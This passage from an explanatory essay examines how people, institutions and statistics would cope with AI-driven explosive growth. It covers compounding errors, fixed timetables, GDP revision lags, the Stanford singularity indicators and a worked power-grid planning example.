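The best bet was the lowest range, up to 6,400, which wins 80% of the time. Only 6% of the students chose it. The most popular choice, picked by 43%, was the range from 12,800 to 19,200, which wins about 12% of the time. It contains 16,000, the answer someone gets by adding 5% of the starting value twelve times. The students' choices were worth about €2 on average, compared with €16 for the best bet.

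The same mistake can also make people guess too low. In another experiment, 127 students estimated the most likely final value of different assets. For the asset with 70% gains and 60% losses, 87% of the students guessed too high. For an asset that gained either 80% or 10% every period, 89% guessed too low because they underestimated the compounding.

Practice helped only a little. In a version with five rounds and feedback after each, 86% of students still put the median too high in the last round. A one-page explanation worked much better, raising the share of correct answers in the first round from zero to 70%. But the page also listed the chance of winning at each price, so the students hardly had to work out the distribution themselves.

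People also expect too narrow a range of outcomes. Ensthaler and colleagues asked 29 students in London about an asset that moved up or down by about 20% in each of 140 periods. In every round, at least 89% of them underestimated the spread, even though they had calculators.

These experiments used independent shocks, so good and bad periods partly offset each other. In the mixed growth forecast, the uncertain growth rate persists, so the outcomes spread even further apart. Someone who adds growth instead of compounding it would expect output after ten years to be 6 times today's level in the fast case and 1.4 times in the slow one. The forecast's average would then be about 2.3 times today's level, and the two cases would seem close enough for one compromise plan.

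### Institutions with fixed timetables

Many public decisions follow a schedule that doesn't depend on how fast the economy grows. The table shows how many times output would double in some common periods. The times for lawmaking and project approval are assumptions, since both vary widely.

| Timetable | Years | Doublings, 7-year doubling time | Growth factor | Doublings, 2-year doubling time | Growth factor |
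|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term in the US House of Representatives | 2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Passing a major law and putting it into effect (assumed) | 3 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| US presidential term | 4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Approving a large infrastructure project (assumed) | 5 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| European Union's long-term budget | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 11 |
| Ten-year census | 10 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 5 | 32 |

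If economic output doubled every two years, it would grow as much in one four-year presidential term as it now does in 46 years. Voters would judge a president on an economy four times as large as the one they had in mind at the last election. If a seven-year budget fixed spending in advance, that spending would fall to 9% of its original share of the economy by the end.

Faster growth in output would make some timetables obsolete sooner than others. A census counts people, and the population would not grow 32-fold in ten years even if output did. The count would become outdated mainly if people moved quickly to where new industry was. Governments that use it to allocate legislative seats and funding would then have to rely on estimates.

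Thresholds set at a fixed amount of money are a less obvious problem. Suppose a tax meant for the very rich applies only to incomes above ten times today's average. If all incomes grow together, a person with an average income reaches the threshold after 3.3 doublings. That takes 76 years if incomes double every 23 years, 23 years if they double every seven, and less than seven years if they double every two.

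Adjusting the threshold for inflation would not prevent this, because the problem comes from real growth. Lawmakers could instead tie the threshold to average income. Fixed thresholds apply to income in current dollars, so if prices fell sharply during a boom, they would last longer than these figures suggest.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into ten years, while people and institutions keep roughly their present pace. They expect this because the amount of research AI can do is growing far faster than the amount people can do. Once the two are comparable, total research effort would grow much faster than it does now.

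To show what much faster progress might be like, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would take place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the start of the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a much riskier decision.

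If everything sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. The danger is that technology speeds up while human thought, learning and negotiation do not, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration. They compare it to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Official schedules could add to the delay. During the pandemic, US regulators held a key meeting on the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the final trial results came out. The rules required them to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If output doubled every two years, the economy would grow by about 3% in a month, about as much as the world economy now grows in a year.

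A century of technological progress accounts for only part of a century of economic growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that technology has raised average incomes by about 1% a year over the past century, which makes incomes 2.7 times as high after a hundred years. If that progress happened in ten years and the new technology spread through the economy at once, incomes would double about every seven years. They don't expect it to spread that fast, but they think robots and automated factories could add much more growth. With a two-year doubling time, the economy would grow as much in a decade as it would in 115 years at today's pace.

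Institutions can also speed up. Parliaments sometimes pass emergency laws in days, and a regulator can shorten a notice period once the delay does enough harm. AI advisers might help officials draft rules and compare options. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such advice could help significantly, but they think the speed of human thought and official schedules would still limit good decisions. Rules on procurement and secrecy also keep many officials from using the best AI systems.

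Slow institutions would also slow growth. In Binder's one-sector example, output doubled in 8.3 months without construction delays. If every new factory took five years to approve and build, output would double in 2.6 years, or in 3.6 years if people reinvested only half of it. An economy with these delays could still grow very fast, but its output would not double every two years.

Institutions that are slow to approve projects also slow growth, which partly limits how far the economy can outpace them. The gap would be widest where growth needs little permission, as in software, or where one country approves projects much faster than its neighbors. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest using sensible safety rules to slow the fastest period of change, but warn that a country acting alone might just fall behind.

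### Late information

If output doubles every two years, it rises by 9% a quarter, compared with 2.5% for a seven-year doubling time and 0.7% at today's world growth rate. Official statistics measure growth with a delay. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes GDP about 30 days after each quarter ends, and revised estimates after 60 and 90 days (BEA 2026, *The Reliability of BEA Statistics*). It revises the figures again every fall and more thoroughly about every five years.

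A quarter's GDP is a total for three months, so it best describes the economy in the middle of the quarter, about 75 days before the first estimate comes out. With a two-year doubling time, output has grown by 7% from that midpoint when the first estimate comes out, and by 14% when the third does.

Revisions to growth estimates matter most when growth is only beginning to speed up. From 2000 to 2024, the estimated growth rate changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points between the first and third estimates, though these revisions have become smaller in recent years. BEA (2023) reports an average change of 1.2 points between the first estimate and the latest. A revision of that size could easily cancel out a reported rise in growth from 2% to 3%, but not a rise to 41%.

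GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret a small change. According to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the first estimate of 3.4% was slightly above the average of 3.1% since 1947. Most of the improvement on the previous quarter came from inventories, or unsold goods. Firms can't add to these at a rising pace for long, so the increase was poor evidence of a boom. The Bureau of Economic Analysis later revised its estimate to 4.3%, mainly because investment and consumer spending were stronger than it had first estimated.

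A gradual acceleration would leave little time to respond. Suppose the continuous growth rate starts at 3% and rises in a straight line over ten years to 34.7%, the rate at which output doubles every two years. A cautious government that waits for a full year of quarterly figures showing average growth above 5% will have them about 16 months after the acceleration begins. If it then starts a project that takes five years, output more than doubles before the project is finished.

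Nowcasts provide some information sooner. They estimate growth in the current quarter from monthly data, and the one Chinn charts for the last quarter of 2026 was available more than a month before the quarter ended. But nowcasts rely on past relationships between the monthly data and GDP, and these could no longer hold in an economy whose industries were changing quickly.

### Indicators of acceleration

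The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 measures that should eventually change if AI causes explosive growth in the United States. The list builds on six tests that the economist William Nordhaus proposed for an "economic singularity", a point after which growth would rise rapidly as computers improved. He expected productivity growth, capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock to rise, and the lab kept these three tests.

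Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) drops three of Nordhaus's indicators. Two are hard to measure because they depend on how easily capital can replace labor and how much productivity growth official statistics miss. For the third, Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output, but the lab points out that automation could eventually have the opposite effect by letting each machine produce more.

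To rate an indicator, the lab fits a trend to data from about 1997 to 2019. It then simulates how much the indicator would vary by chance if it had stayed at its 2010 trend level. If the indicator's average for the past year is higher than 80% of the simulated values, the lab counts it as mild evidence, and if it is higher than 95%, as strong evidence. The table gives the ratings for July 2026.

| Evidence of explosive growth | Indicators |
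|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; computing and communications equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output; growth in output per hour; growth in total factor productivity; growth in energy use; capital's share of the electronics supply chain; the highest such share in any industry |

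The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. Output and productivity, the measures that define faster growth, show no break from the past, and neither does capital's share of the electronics supply chain. This share is the part of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counting every supplier. It would reach 100% if machines could make more electronics without human labor, so it is the closest of the 12 measures to a test of whether the economy can reproduce itself.

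The two strong ratings are weaker than they sound, because a long, slow increase can earn one without any recent acceleration. Both measures were already rising before modern AI, and the lab deliberately compares them with their 2010 levels rather than with a continuation of the old trend, because it counts a persistent rise as evidence.

Even if nothing had changed since 2010, about two or three of the 12 indicators would be rated mild or strong by chance. Six is more than that, but several of the six measure overlapping things, and most have other possible causes. For example, worries about public debt can raise interest rates, and electric cars can raise demand for electricity.

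Ratings can also change quickly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) counted three mild ratings for May, and the real interest rate has since become a fourth. Even the lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, seems to have interpreted some data more optimistically than the lab's tracker rates them. He told Fortune in February that the economy was entering a "harvest phase" in which investments in AI would start to pay off. Five months later, the tracker still showed no break in productivity growth. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes the evidence of economy-wide gains as early and mixed.

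The opposite danger is that the indicators will stay neutral for too long. The lab chose measures of direct economic impact, which respond late, and it averages each over a year. The average therefore describes the economy as it was about six months earlier, and output that doubles every two years grows by 19% in six months.

Nordhaus concluded in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) that the singularity was not near. According to a forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, the paper implied that it would not come before 2100. That date depends on past trends continuing, so it is weak evidence against a sudden change.

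Earlier warning has to come from the AI industry. Korinek expects money, chips, skilled people and energy to flow into AI first, while AI systems improve quickly. Faster science in other fields and a fall in the value of office work would follow, and then fast growth in the whole economy. The early signs give planners more time but are less reliable, because an investment boom that ended in a crash would start the same way.

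### Three ways to plan a power grid

A power company that doesn't know how fast the economy will grow could commit to new lines now, wait, or build in stages. Suppose the lines would serve a group of factories. If growth stays slow, nobody will need them. If output starts doubling every two years, the factories will need the lines in five years, and each year without them will cost the region $16 billion in lost production. The company needs two years to get land and permits and three more to build the lines. It would take two and a half years to be sure that growth had sped up. These numbers are illustrative, and all costs are present values.

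**Commit now.** The company spends $10 billion. The lines are ready on time in the fast case and useless in the slow one.

If the company waits, it spends nothing unless growth speeds up. If growth does speed up, the company starts building the lines two and a half years late, and the region loses $40 billion of production on top of the $10 billion for the lines.

If the company **builds in stages**, it spends $2 billion on land and permits now and starts construction only if growth meets conditions it has agreed on beforehand with regulators and customers. In the fast case, construction costs another $10 billion, because many other projects are competing for the same workers. The lines are ready six months late, which costs $8 billion.

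| Plan | Cost in the slow case | Cost in the fast case | Average cost with a 20% chance of fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Wait | $0 | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| Build in stages | $2 billion | $20 billion | $5.6 billion |

If committing and waiting were the only choices, the company should commit when the chance of fast growth is above 20%. Building in stages changes the decision. With a chance p of fast growth, its average cost in billions of dollars is

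2(1 − p) + 20p

Waiting costs 50p, and committing costs 10 whatever p is. Waiting is cheapest when p is below about 6%, building in stages is cheapest between 6% and 44%, and committing is cheapest above 44%. People who disagree strongly about growth could still agree to buy the land and permits.

The range depends on the assumed costs. If a year of shortage cost half as much, building in stages would be cheapest between about 13% and 57%. If the company couldn't divide the project, as with a single large dam, it could only commit or wait.

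False alarms make building in stages less attractive. Suppose that if growth stays slow, there is a 30% chance that the conditions are met anyway and the company builds lines nobody needs. Its average cost in the slow case then rises from $2 billion to $5 billion, and building in stages is cheapest only when the chance of fast growth is between about 14% and 33%. If that chance is 20%, building in stages remains the cheapest plan until the chance of a false alarm reaches 55%.

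GDP growth would be a poor condition for this company to use because the figures are published late and are a weak guide to growth in one region. Signed contracts from factories, with deposits they lose if they withdraw, would be much better evidence. The company could require two unrelated signs, such as enough deposits and two quarters of unusually fast growth in electricity use. This would prevent many false alarms but might delay the start.

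Agreeing early on the conditions for acting also prevents a long argument when the evidence arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a series of modest advances could add up to a huge change without people seeing any one of them as a reason to act. They suggest agreeing on a clear trigger point, such as AI automating half the work of machine learning researchers. That point might come well before any change in GDP, but outsiders would find it hard to verify, and AI companies could have reasons to overstate or understate how much of the work AI was doing.

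Governments can write laws in a similar way. A parliament could vote now for income support that begins automatically if wages stay below a set share of national income for a year. This would save the time needed to pass a new law, but the support still couldn't begin until the data were available.

### The case against planning for fast growth

Building for fast growth that never comes can waste a lot of money. A power company that prepared for five doublings in ten years would have about 24 times the capacity it needed in the slow case. Its customers would probably pay for the unused capacity through higher bills. The workers and materials could have gone toward building homes or hospitals that people needed anyway.

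False alarms also do harm that the grid example leaves out. If officials declare an economic transformation and nothing happens, people will be less likely to believe them the next time. Some governments would then respond late to a real acceleration.

Some policies make sense only if fast growth arrives. A government might borrow an extra 3% of GDP every year, expecting a boom to make the debt small relative to the economy. If the boom doesn't come and the interest rate equals the growth rate, the government will owe an extra 30% of GDP after ten years. A worker who stops saving for retirement because they expect everyone to be rich soon takes a similar gamble.

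Planning around average output makes these mistakes more likely, because a tiny chance of very fast growth can dominate the average. With a 1% chance of two-year doublings, the fast case contributes 10.2 times starting output to the average after twenty years, and the slow case contributes 1.8 times. Raising that chance from 1% to 2% would nearly double the average, but nobody can estimate the chance of explosive growth to within one percentage point. Anyone could therefore justify almost any plan by choosing a slightly different probability.

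Uncertainty about growth is a good argument against large commitments, but a much weaker one against cheap preparation. Tying tax thresholds to average income would cost little if growth stayed slow, and faster permits would also help build ordinary housing and power lines. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to train staff now and let them use advanced AI securely, which could improve public services at any growth rate. But each preparation takes some money and attention, and a small town with an aging water system probably has better uses for both than planning for output to double every two years.
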